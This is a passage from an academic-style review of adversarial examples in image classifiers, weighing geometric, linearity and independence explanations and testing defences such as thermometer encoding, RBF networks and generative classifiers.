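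The guarantee is weak when U is large. If every pixel of a class stays within half of its range, U is at least 2ⁿ, and the formula guarantees nothing until the change reaches about 0.47 per pixel, regardless of the number of pixels. A change of that size is not a small perturbation. The formula is also of little use for L-infinity attacks on the cube, because when n is large it requires a perturbation too large to be interesting.

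Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that real images are far from evenly spread, and that they become more concentrated as resolution rises because neighbouring pixels are more alike. Shafahi and colleagues largely agree. They compared classifiers trained on enlarged MNIST digits (3,136 inputs) and on CIFAR-10 images (3,072 inputs). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, and they conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of inputs. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison shows that dimension alone doesn't determine vulnerability, but it doesn't establish that complexity explains the difference.

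Fawzi and colleagues extended the geometric argument to images generated smoothly from random numbers. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* raises a similar objection to this work, which is that people seem to classify images robustly with few errors. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises this family of results as covering any classifier that divides such a space into a few sizeable regions, but real image classes may not be sizeable in that sense.

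### The same photographs at several sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much of the cube real image classes occupy. They fitted a box, aligned with the principal components, around the images in each class and wrote its volume as exp(−λn). In photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the classes occupied a smaller fraction of the cube at the larger size. If U is at least one over that volume, Shafahi's formula gives no guarantee until the change per pixel reaches about 0.50 at the smaller size and 0.96 at the larger one. Typical attacks in the study needed changes of only 0.001 to 0.01.

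The estimate is rough because the classes had too few photographs for the researchers to compute a volume without adding many altered copies. But the gap is so large that the theorem almost certainly doesn't explain why real attacks succeed. This doesn't prove that a robust classifier exists, since two classes can each occupy very little space and still lie close together.

Larger images were generally easier to attack. The researchers shrank images of seeds, food and computer-generated scenes to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They trained 192 networks on them, using four designs, each with ordinary training and with each of three defences. They then searched for the smallest mean squared change that would make a network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This change generally became smaller as resolution rose, even for networks with defences. Forcing a network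 to choose a particular wrong class required only a modestly larger change, and the difference also shrank as resolution rose.

These photographs gain real detail as they get larger, which makes them a better test than images enlarged by copying pixels. But the cause is harder to isolate, because the three convolutional networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and changing the image size also changed how well the images suited that training. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from the geometry of the data or from the networks.

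### How much of image space a class fills

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues proposed that the important dimension is that of the set of all inputs a network confidently assigns to a class, rather than that of the input or the data. If that set fills most of image space, any photograph will be close to it.

Goodfellow and colleagues found something similar in 2014 when they tested networks on pure noise. The maxout network confidently classified nearly every image as a digit, while the RBF network, which is much less linear, did so for none. They also showed that an attacker can choose the class. On CIFAR-10, adding one gradient step to random noise led to a confident classification as the chosen class 75.3% of the time on average. The rate was 100% for frogs and trucks and 24.7% for airplanes.

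Salvatore and colleagues sampled the confident region of a class by starting from uniform noise and following the gradient until the network gave that class a probability above 90%. They then measured how many directions the samples varied in, using the participation ratio

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component and D is the number of inputs. If ten directions vary equally and the rest don't vary, the ratio is 10. A second estimate compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours.

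| Images confidently assigned to one CIFAR-10 class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | about 10 | about 20 |
| Samples from an ordinary network | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Samples from the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

Across 18 networks, robust accuracy fell as this dimension rose. The squared distance from random noise to the confident region also shrank, from about 600 to nearly zero. Networks trained on ImageNet showed the same trends.

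The correlation is clear, but part of it probably comes from how the researchers collected the samples. For a million images of pure uniform noise, the formula gives a participation ratio of about 3,063. The 3,060 for an ordinary network is almost the same, which mainly shows that the starting noise needed very little change to produce a confident answer. Robust networks require larger changes, which leave the samples less like noise and lower the ratio. On this reading, the dimension is another measure of how easily a network can be fooled, starting from noise instead of photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave about the same dimension for a string of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom", which also suggests that the measure depends heavily on the starting noise.

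To support a causal reading, Salvatore and colleagues model the confident region as an ellipsoid. As its dimension rises from very low to the full 3,072, its squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. That still leaves a distance of about 7, while the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per input allows an L2 change of at most 1.74. The model shows why a higher-dimensional region should be closer, but it doesn't show that the region would be close enough to attack.

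Tanay and Griffin's half-images are a counterexample to any general rule that higher input dimension makes classifiers easier to attack. Their linear classifier adds up the pixels on the right, so noise images score close to zero and about half of all possible images belong to each class. If a logistic curve turns the scores into probabilities, about 46% of the whole cube is confidently classified as white, and this region extends in all 10,000 dimensions. Yet an attacker still has to change every pixel on the right by 0.5, because the region is far from the images in the other class, even though it is close to noise.

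Salvatore and colleagues checked this difference in real networks. Distances measured from natural images correlated strongly with those measured from noise, so the half-images may be unusual. However, one of their networks had a robust accuracy of 43% even though its confident region for frogs had a participation ratio of 3,016. A class can apparently fill nearly every direction in a network that resists many attacks.

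To test whether dimension is a cause, researchers would have to change it without training on perturbed photographs. For example, they could train a network to give low-confidence answers to noise, and to noise altered by many gradient steps, then attack it on ordinary photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the first part in 2014, training a maxout network to make no confident errors on Gaussian noise without losing accuracy on digits, but a single gradient-sign step from noise still fooled it. Counting only confident errors could also mislead, since a network that gives low-confidence answers everywhere would have no confident region but might still choose the wrong class. Researchers could also do the opposite and train a robust network to give confident answers to noise far from any photograph. If it stayed robust on photographs, a large confident region could not be enough to cause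 adversarial examples.

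## How linear are trained networks?

Goodfellow and colleagues assume that trained networks behave almost linearly, which their critics also dispute. The assumption combines two claims. FGSM relies on the network being nearly linear around each image, over the distance an attack covers. The linear account of transfer requires that the network as a whole resemble a single linear classifier trained on the same data.

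A network could be close to linear locally but not overall, or the reverse. The function |x| is exactly linear on each side of zero, but no single straight line approximates it well. A straight line with tiny, rapid ripples is nearly linear overall, but its slope at any one point poorly predicts its value a short distance away.

### Gradient and curvature

For a perturbation δ within the budget ε, the change in the loss J has two parts:

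J(x + δ) − J(x) = δ·∇J(x) + R(δ)

The first-order term, δ·∇J(x), is the straight-line prediction, and it can't exceed ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The remainder R(δ) is the error in that prediction. It depends on how much the gradient changes on the way from x to x + δ:

R(δ) = ∫₀¹ δ·(∇J(x + tδ) − ∇J(x)) dt

The gradient of each score changes gradually in a smooth network, which is curvature in the ordinary sense, but in a ReLU network it jumps where units switch on or off.

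The scores split in the same way. Suppose the correct class leads its closest rival by 1, and the attacker uses the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Four imaginary networks could respond like this:

| Network | First-order term | Remainder | Lead after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, small gradient | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Linear, large gradient | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| Curved, small gradient | −0.2 | −2.8 | −2 |
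| Curved, large gradient | −3 | +2.5 | 0.5 |

The two linear networks follow their gradients exactly, but only the one with the large gradient misclassifies the attacked image. The two classifiers for Tanay and Griffin's half-images are also exactly linear, but fooling one takes a budget 100 times larger than fooling the other. Linearity alone therefore doesn't determine whether a network is easy to fool. The linear explanation requires both a small remainder and a first-order term that is large compared with the lead.

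Whether a network appears linear also depends on whether researchers measure its loss or its scores. In the earlier logistic regression example, an attack lowers a score of +5 by 10.5. The loss rises from about 0.007 to 5.5, but the gradient of the loss at the original image predicts a rise of only 0.07. The loss curves sharply along the attack because it is nearly flat where the classifier is confidently correct. The classifier itself is exactly linear, so a curved loss is not evidence that a network is nonlinear.

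### Counting the linear pieces

A ReLU network is linear within each region of image space where no unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an efficient way to calculate exactly where a network passes from one linear piece to the next along a line between two inputs. Along such a line, the input to each first-layer unit changes at a constant rate, so the point where it crosses zero is easy to calculate. Between these crossings, the inputs to the second layer also change at a constant rate, so the same calculation can be repeated layer by layer.

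Their example is a tiny network with two ReLUs that assesses loan applicants by age and income. As an applicant's age rises from 20 to 30 and income from $30,000 to $50,000 a year, the first unit's input rises from −1 to 2 and the second's falls from 4 to −2. The first unit switches on a third of the way through this change and the second switches off two thirds of the way through, so the network's output has three linear pieces.

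To test the linear explanation, Sotoudeh and Thakur drew lines from test images to FGSM versions that the network misclassified, and measured the density of linear pieces, or the number per unit of distance, along each line. For comparison, they moved the same images equally far in a random direction. They repeated this with networks trained on PGD examples and networks trained with DiffAI, which uses provable bounds on the network's outputs over the whole budget. The table gives median ratios of one density to another.

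| Comparison | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM direction to random direction, ordinary network | 1.36 | 1.78 |
| FGSM direction to random direction, PGD-trained network | 1.22 | 1.84 |
| FGSM direction to random direction, DiffAI network | 0.98 | 1.67 |
| Ordinary network to DiffAI network, FGSM direction | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Ordinary network to PGD-trained network, FGSM direction | 0.88 | 1.48 |

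In ordinary networks, the attack direction usually crossed more linear pieces than a random one. Sotoudeh and Thakur also report that robustly trained networks had up to five times fewer pieces, but that maximum comes from networks trained with DiffAI. The PGD-trained MNIST network had slightly more pieces than the ordinary one, so robust training doesn't always lower the count.

Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that they have falsified the assumption behind the linear explanation, which they take to be that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece. A defender can reply that the explanation needs only approximate linearity, since FGSM would work just as well if the line between the two images crossed a hundred pieces with almost the same slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur anticipate this reply, and they also compared the gradient at each original image with the gradient on every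 piece along the line, weighting longer pieces more heavily. The difference averaged more than 250%, from which they infer that the straight-line prediction is poor.

This is a better objection than the count of pieces, but it doesn't measure the error in the prediction. For a step along the gradient, a lemma in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) shows that the relative error in the predicted change is at most the largest relative change in the gradient within the step's length. If the gradient never changes by more than 10%, the prediction is off by at most 10%. If it changes by 250%, the bound is too loose to be useful, but the prediction could still be accurate.

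The gradient can change a lot without making the straight-line prediction wrong, because only the part of the gradient along the step affects the result. Suppose the gradient keeps its original component along the step and gains a new one, 2.5 times as long as the original gradient, at right angles to the step. The gradient has changed by 250%, but the prediction is still exact. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so the gradient can change in many directions at right angles to the step. Such changes would also help an attacker who recalculates the gradient and turns towards the new component, which could partly explain why PGD does better than FGSM. A few images with very small starting gradients can also make the average percentage change large.

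The count of pieces has a different weakness because it partly measures sensitivity. A unit switches when a perturbation moves its input past zero, so a perturbation that changes the input more is more likely to switch the unit. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2025) derives an approximate formula for the density of boundaries between pieces near the data. In this formula, each unit that can affect the output contributes the length of its gradient multiplied by how likely its input is to be near the switching point. An attack direction may therefore cross more boundaries because it changes the hidden units' inputs more, and DiffAI networks may have fewer pieces because their units are less sensitive.

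Patel and Montúfar cite experiments by Humayun and colleagues (2024) in which the number of linear pieces near the data dropped late in training while robustness rose, and they obtained similar results. They also prove a bound that connects a low density of boundaries between pieces with an output that varies little over the data, but they describe this only as a possible route to understanding robustness. The connection must depend on conditions that a plain linear classifier doesn't meet, since such a classifier has no boundaries and can still have a large gradient.

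### Training networks to be more linear

Several training experiments found that making networks more linear makes them harder to fool, the opposite of what we would expect if they were vulnerable simply because they are too linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa*, observed that adversarial training makes the loss less curved around each image. They then penalised curvature directly, by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient a short step away, and the networks became more robust. Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, also improved robustness by penalising the loss's largest departure from its linear approximation within the perturbation budget.

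The method of Qin and colleagues follows from the split into a first-order term and a remainder. The loss can't change by more than

|δ·∇J(x)| + |R(δ)|

so a network with small values of both must be robust. Their training penalises the first-order term as well as the remainder, so the improvement can't come from linearity alone.

Penalising only the curvature of the loss doesn't isolate the effect of linearity either. For logistic regression, the curvature of the loss in the direction of the weights is p(1 − p)‖w‖², where p is the probability of the correct class. Penalising this quantity favours smaller weights, even though the classifier is already exactly linear. In a deep network, too, the loss may be less curved because the scores have smaller gradients, not because they are more linear. These experiments refute the idea that any increase in linearity is harmful, but they don't show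 how much of the benefit comes from linear scores.

Training on FGSM examples alone can have the opposite effect. Goodfellow et al. used it in 2014 to make networks more robust to one-step attacks, but Mądry et al. later showed that multi-step attacks still defeat such networks, as Bubeck et al. recount. In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that accuracy under PGD can suddenly collapse to almost nothing during training while accuracy under FGSM stays high.

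*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) connects this collapse with a loss of local linearity. When the collapse happens, gradients at nearby inputs within the perturbation budget no longer point in similar directions. Training the network to keep these gradients aligned prevented the collapse in the paper's experiments.

FGSM training checks the network only at the end of the step. The network can do well there by becoming either less sensitive or more curved. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 at the original image, trails by 1 halfway along the step, and leads by 1 again at the end. FGSM fails against this network, but PGD can stop halfway and succeed. The curvature hides the vulnerability from a one-step attack without removing it, so a network that resists FGSM isn't necessarily robust.

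More recently, *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025) deliberately makes parts of a network linear for certified robustness, which means a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction. A ReLU complicates such a proof if its input could be on either side of zero. A common method bounds its output between two straight lines. If the input can range from −1 to 3, the upper line is 0.75z + 0.75, which allows an output of 0.75 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. These gaps accumulate from layer to layer, and replacing the ReLU with a linear function removes its gap.

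Han and Kim take an adversarially trained network and find the ReLUs whose uncertain outputs most affect the next layer. They replace those ReLUs with linear functions and continue adversarial training. They report that this improves certified robustness and lowers the network's calculated sensitivity to about that of networks trained specifically for certification.

Part of this gain may come from easier proofs, since a tighter bound can certify a network that was already robust. Replacing such a ReLU with a linear function of slope at most 1 can increase the network's true local sensitivity, although Han and Kim state that it never does. For example, if two identical ReLUs cancel exactly, making one of them linear raises the sensitivity from zero. Their reasoning works better for calculated upper bounds on sensitivity, which ignore such cancellation. Even so, the results show that a network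 can become partly more linear and easier to certify at the same time.

### Networks with random weights

The best theoretical support for the linear explanation comes from untrained networks. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) study ReLU networks with random weights in which each layer is much smaller than the one before. They prove that for most such networks and most inputs x, an L2 change of about ‖x‖/√n is enough to reverse the sign of the output, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of inputs. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 0.26% of the image's L2 norm.

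The theorem doesn't depend on how the data are distributed, unlike the geometric arguments of Shafahi and colleagues. The vulnerability comes from the network, and the theorem applies even when a robust classifier exists for the same task.

The proof doesn't require the network to be nearly linear. The gradient may change direction as the input moves away from its starting point x, as long as it doesn't shrink much. At x, the output is unlikely to be much larger than its typical size. Within a short distance of x, only a few of the active units switch off, and the rest keep the gradient from becoming small. An attacker who keeps following the gradient therefore changes the output at a steady rate until its sign flips.

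In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham also trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd from even MNIST digits. They scaled every image to a length of 28, so that ‖x‖/√n equals 1. For most of the 1,000 digits tested, gradient descent found an adversarial example at a distance of a few units. That roughly fits the prediction, although the theorem doesn't cover trained weights.

Bubeck and colleagues prove something closer to the 2014 claim. Their network has one hidden layer of k units,

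f(x) = (1/√k) Σᵢ aᵢψ(wᵢ·x)

where ψ is the activation function, each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and the random weight vectors wᵢ have lengths of about 1. For an input of length √n and a smooth activation function, three facts hold with high probability:

- The output is around 1 in size.
- The gradient also has a length of around 1.
- The curvature is at most around 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

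With 10,000 inputs, x has a length of 100. Over a step of length 3, the gradient changes by around 3% of its own length, ignoring constants, so the output changes almost linearly. A single gradient step of that length can change the output by about 3, which is usually enough to reverse its sign and so produce an adversarial example. The paper proves the same for ReLU networks with somewhat more units than inputs. In both cases, the number of units can't be exponentially large. Bubeck and colleagues call this a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis.

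*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) proves a similar result for a wider range of activation functions. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett and colleagues, 2021) covers networks with more layers. According to *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), this line of work shows that a random network's output is roughly linear around an input.

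However, Dirksen and colleagues point out that the key step in all these proofs is showing that the gradient is large. The theorems therefore mostly establish that the first-order term is large. If the network is also nearly linear, an attacker can exploit that gradient in one step, but Daniely and Schacham prove that an attacker can succeed without near-linearity by taking many small steps.

The theorems' assumption of random weights also limits how far they apply to real classifiers, because training can increase the correct class's lead and change both the gradient and the curvature. Some results extend to extremely wide networks, which can fit their training data with weights that hardly move from their starting values, but the weights move much further in networks that learn their own features.

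### Resemblance to a single linear classifier

Random networks also give a simple example of overall resemblance to a linear function. Bubeck and colleagues note that an attacker can fool their ReLU network on almost any input by stepping forwards or backwards along one fixed direction, the sum of all the vectors aᵢwᵢ. The attacker has to choose which way to step, but doesn't need the gradient at each input.

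A short calculation shows why. The output of a ReLU is half its input plus half the absolute value of its input:

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2

The first halves add up to a linear classifier whose weights point along the fixed direction. In a wide network, for inputs spread evenly in all directions, this linear part accounts for about 73% of the variation in the output. The network is therefore fairly close to a linear classifier before training, although that classifier is unrelated to the task.

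Zhang, Yu and colleagues use the same direction to prove that, for a random network with one hidden layer, the one-step perturbations for many inputs are linearly separable by class with high probability. They use only the perturbations, without the inputs themselves, and label each one with the class of the input it came from. The proof also works for very wide networks that have fitted their training data while staying close to their starting weights.

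They found a similar pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at a low learning rate, where a linear classifier trained on the perturbations of training images could also classify those of test images. With a higher learning rate, other attacks or adversarial training, the linear classifier was less accurate, but it was still much more accurate than the best linear classifier is on the images themselves.

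This suggests that the gradients at different images have something in common, which would help explain why a perturbation made for one image or network often works on another. It doesn't show that the network classifies images as a linear classifier would. The attack uses the correct label to choose which way to push the scores, so the perturbation contains information about the label. A network trained on such examples could learn to predict the label from the perturbation, which may also contribute to the failure of FGSM training.

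*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran et al., 2019) reports that a linear classifier can account for nearly all of a network's improvement early in training. The network later learns more complex patterns but keeps what it has in common with the linear classifier. The stronger hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues, that networks resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data, therefore describes early training fairly well.

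Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested which features a network uses when several predict the class. Some of their artificial datasets contain one feature that a linear classifier could use and others that predict the class equally well but require a more complex rule. For example, a feature's middle values might indicate one class, and its high and low values the other. The networks relied almost entirely on the linear feature. Scrambling it reduced their accuracy to roughly chance, while scrambling the complex features made almost no difference.

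A preference for linear cues could make a network easier to fool. An attacker might have to change several features to fool a network that combined them all, but a network that relies on the linear feature fails as soon as the attacker changes that one. The network would rely on the linear feature even if it were easier to change than the others, because this preference doesn't depend on how robust a feature is.

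These datasets offer the network a sufficient linear cue, which photographs generally don't. A network that classifies photographs much better than any linear classifier must also use other patterns. A linear component that a network learns early and keeps doesn't necessarily cause most of its later vulnerability. The evidence suggests that trained networks resemble linear classifiers enough to have some weaknesses in common, but not enough for a linear classifier to be a good model of a fully trained network.

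### Measuring how much of the damage is linear

Researchers could test local linearity more directly by looking at the scores along a successful attack. They would start with the smallest perturbation δ they can find that brings an image to the boundary with some wrong class. Let g(x) be the correct class's lead over that particular class at the original image. The lead is zero at the boundary, so the share of the damage that the gradient predicts is

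−δ·∇g(x) / g(x)

If the lead is 5 and the gradient predicts a drop of 4.5, the linear share is 90%, and the straight-line prediction is accurate almost all the way to the boundary. If the gradient predicts a drop of 1, the share is 20%, and curvature accounts for the other 80% of the drop. Using scores instead of the loss avoids the loss's misleading curvature, and fixing the wrong class avoids artificial jumps when a different wrong class gets the second-highest score. Unlike a comparison of whole gradients, this test measures only changes along the attack.

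A high linear share would confirm that attacks work as Goodfellow and colleagues described, but an exactly linear classifier has a share of 100% whether or not it is robust. Researchers would therefore also need to divide g(x) by the dual norm of ∇g(x), which gives the budget an attack would need if the network were exactly linear. If differences in this ratio explained most of the differences in robust accuracy between equally accurate networks, large gradients would be the immediate cause of the vulnerability. The tilted boundaries, fragile features or overlapping directions that other accounts propose could still explain why the gradients are large.

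To test whether linearity itself causes the vulnerability, researchers would have to train networks with the same accuracy and ratio but different curvature in their scores. The linear explanation would gain support if the more curved networks were harder to fool with PGD and other strong attacks, and not just with FGSM.

To test how closely a network resembles a linear model overall, researchers could train a linear classifier on the same images, then attack the network once using only combinations of the classifier's weight vectors and once using only directions perpendicular to them. If the shared linear component were the main weakness, the first attack should succeed with smaller perturbations. The 2013 results on MNIST suggest that it might not, since perturbations made for linear models had to be larger than those made for the networks themselves to cause many errors.

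## Does dropping linearity or independence remove the vulnerability?

If linearity or independence makes classifiers easy to fool, a classifier built without it should be harder to fool. Each proposed remedy tests that prediction, but few of the results are conclusive, because a remedy can fail without having fully removed the assumption or seem to succeed because it was tested only against weak attacks. Less linearity doesn't always mean more safety, since training networks to be more linear has made some of them harder to fool. Every remedy is also limited by the features the classifier uses. If an altered input has the same features as a harmless one, no classifier that uses only those features can tell them apart.

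### Units that respond only near a stored pattern

The radial basis function (RBF) network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested in 2014 is highly nonlinear. Each unit's response shrinks as the input moves away from a stored pattern μ in any direction, for example in proportion to exp(−‖x − μ‖²/2σ²).

Small changes still add up in an RBF unit. Changing each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.25 moves the image an L2 distance of 7. If the move is at right angles to the line from the stored pattern to the image, the squared distance grows by 49, and with σ² = 5 the response drops to 0.7% of what it was. A change at right angles to a linear unit's weights would not affect its output. Attacks on an RBF network therefore tend to weaken its responses to all the classes instead of strengthening its response to one wrong class.

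With ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the RBF network's error rate to 55.4%, but the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. Softmax regression had been 79.3% confident in its mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks "naturally immune" because they have low confidence when fooled. That description is generous, since the network still misclassified more than half of the altered digits. Low confidence is useful in a cheque reader that can pass doubtful cheques to a person, but less so in a spam filter that must either deliver or block each message. The paper also reports only a one-step attack, which is a weak test of a strongly curved model.

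The network also generalises poorly. Moving a digit by a few pixels can take it far from every stored pattern. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a trade-off in which linear units respond to too much and RBF units to too little. They tried to combine the strengths of both in deeper networks of quadratic units, but ran into the training problems described earlier. The RBF result is some evidence that linearity contributes to confident errors, but it comes from a model of limited practical use.

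### Breaking linearity at the input

Buckman, Roy, Raffel and Goodfellow proposed a more practical method, thermometer encoding, in 2018. It was meant to break the linearity that Goodfellow had blamed for adversarial vulnerability in a 2014 paper. It replaces each pixel value with a row of binary digits, one per threshold, like the marks on a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The values 0.72 and 0.75 get the same code, so changing one to the other has no effect. A weighted sum of the digits is a step function of the original pixel value, and training can set the height of each step separately.

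According to the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, the encoding should help because it masks small changes and makes gradients harder for an attacker to compute.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. Suppose pixel values are spread evenly and the attacker can raise each by 0.031, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. With ten levels, 69% of the pixels stay at the same level, so changing them has no effect. The other 31% cross a threshold, and each counts as if it had risen by 0.1. If all the steps between levels have the same height, the average effect is 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.031, the same as without the encoding. Photographs have pixels near every threshold, unlike MNIST digits, which rounding did protect.

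The second reason concerns the attacker's tools rather than the classifier. A staircase function is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the thresholds, so its gradient is useless to an attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested a better tool. Their attack runs the real network forwards, staircase included, but replaces the staircase with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but it still finds adversarial examples.

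| CIFAR-10 network, ε = 0.031 | Accuracy under the proposers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy in the same study, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the training, which used the weaker attack from the paper that proposed the encoding and so didn't prepare the network for a stronger one.

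The encoding removed the slope at each point, but it may not have broken the kind of linearity that matters. The attack worked by following a smooth stand-in, which suggests that the network's output still changed fairly steadily over a distance of ε. The attack's success therefore doesn't show that breaking linearity is no help.

### How a missing gradient passes for robustness

Suppose we round every score from the three-feature classifier at the start to the nearest 0.01. The rounded classifier makes almost the same decisions, so it is just as easy to fool, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD (projected gradient descent) follows the gradient, so it never leaves the starting point, and a researcher who relied on it would wrongly report that the classifier resists every attack.

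Athalye and colleagues call this problem obfuscated gradients and describe three ways a defence can cause it. The defence can contain steps that have no useful gradient, as thermometer encoding does. It can add randomness, so that a gradient computed on one run is a poor guide to the next. Or it can pass the input through so many computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. Seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the perturbation limits that the defenders had chosen.

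Four checks can reveal a misleading robustness result. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single large step, and an attacker who can see inside the network should do at least as well as one who can't. An attack with a large enough budget should fool any classifier every time. Random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples that gradient methods miss. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training failed the second check in its proposers' own results, where adversarial examples made for a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access left it at 80%.

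### Kernel machines and random forests

Malware detectors provide a test with less room for argument about what people can see, because the attacker needs only to keep the program working. Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*, built a detector for malicious Flash files, a format once common for web animations and games. It counts items such as frames, sounds and calls to system functions. The researchers kept 50 features, capped each count at 10, and trained three kinds of classifier on half of a collection of 6,635 files:

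- a linear support vector machine
- a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which scores a file by its similarity to stored training files
- a random forest, in which many decision trees vote, each after a series of yes/no questions about the features

The nonlinear classifiers were better at ordinary detection. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless files, the random forest caught more than 80% of the malware, while the linear model did poorly.

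The simulated attacker could add items to a malicious file but not remove any, since removing something might break the malware. After 100 additions, both support vector machines failed to detect any of the malicious files. Replacing the weighted sum of features with an RBF kernel therefore gave no lasting protection, even though the kernel uses the same kind of local response that had made the 2014 network's confidence so low. One reason may be that a detector cannot abstain. When a file is unlike all the stored ones, the similarities fall to almost zero and the classifier's constant term determines the label.

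The random forest still caught 40% of the attack files, but those files were made to fool the RBF machine. The researchers reused them because a forest's output also changes in steps, which leaves no gradient for an attack to follow. Maiorca and colleagues warn that such files may not transfer well, and that an attack designed for forests might do much better. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the nonlinear forest is harder to fool or only harder to attack with this method.

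### Modelling how features depend on each other

A classifier can drop the independence assumption by learning how features occur together in each class. Logistic regression avoids double counting correlated features without learning this, because it models only the boundary between classes. A generative classifier models the inputs themselves. It estimates how probable the whole image would be if it belonged to each class, multiplies that probability by the class's overall frequency, and picks the class with the highest result. A low probability might therefore show that an altered image is unlike anything in its class.

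Goodfellow and colleagues tested this idea in 2014 with a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative network whose hidden units capture dependence between pixels. They chose it because it is differentiable and classifies digits well (0.88% error) without a separate classifier on top, so the attack would act on the generative model itself. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error to 97.5%, higher than the maxout network's. They concluded that being generative isn't enough, but allowed that another kind of generative training might work.

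Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, tried one. They start from naive Bayes and add a hidden description z of the image, which might record something like the slant and thickness of the strokes, and average over its possible values:

p(x | y) = ∫ p(x | z, y) p(z | y) dz

The pixels can be independent given both z and the class, but they are dependent given the class alone. If a pixel at the edge of a stroke is dark, the stroke is more likely to be thick, so the neighbouring pixels are more likely to be dark too.

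The four generative versions differ in whether the model generates the description or the class first, and in whether the class affects the image directly or only through the description. The table gives their accuracy under PGD on MNIST digits and on a simplified CIFAR-10 task of telling airplanes from frogs.

| Generated first | The image depends on | Digits, ε = 0.3 | Airplanes and frogs, ε = 0.05 |
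|---|---|---|---|
| Description | description and class | 4.0% | 67.7% |
| Description | description only | 29.7% | 83.9% |
| Class | description and class | 2.3% | 67.3% |
| Class | description only | 7.4% | 67.9% |

Li and colleagues found these classifiers generally harder to fool than similar networks trained only to tell the classes apart. Two of the comparison networks were already failing on digits under FGSM at ε = 0.2. Hidden gradients don't seem to explain the difference, at least by one common check. An attack that estimated the gradient from the classifier's scores left accuracy on digits between 56% and 79%, so the true gradient was far more useful to the attacker.

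It is unclear whether the improvement comes from dropping independence. The main comparison is between generative networks and other deep networks, not naive Bayes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the assumption. All four versions in the table drop the assumption, yet their accuracy on digits ranges from 2.3% to 29.7%. In every pair, the version that forces all information about the class through the description did better, though only slightly in one case. A non-generative network with the same kind of bottleneck also resisted FGSM fairly well. The bottleneck therefore seems to matter at least as much as modelling dependence.

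A classifier that estimates how probable an image is can also reject improbable ones. On digits, Li and colleagues could detect attacks once ε reached 0.3. On photographs of airplanes and frogs, the same method failed at ε = 0.1, when the changes were already visible. Two of the generative classifiers also correctly classified fewer than half of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images when choosing among all ten classes, and a much larger generative model reached only 72.4%. Li and colleagues raised accuracy to about 90% by feeding the generative classifiers features from an ordinary image network. The combination withstood attacks better than that network alone, but it models the network's features instead of the pixels.

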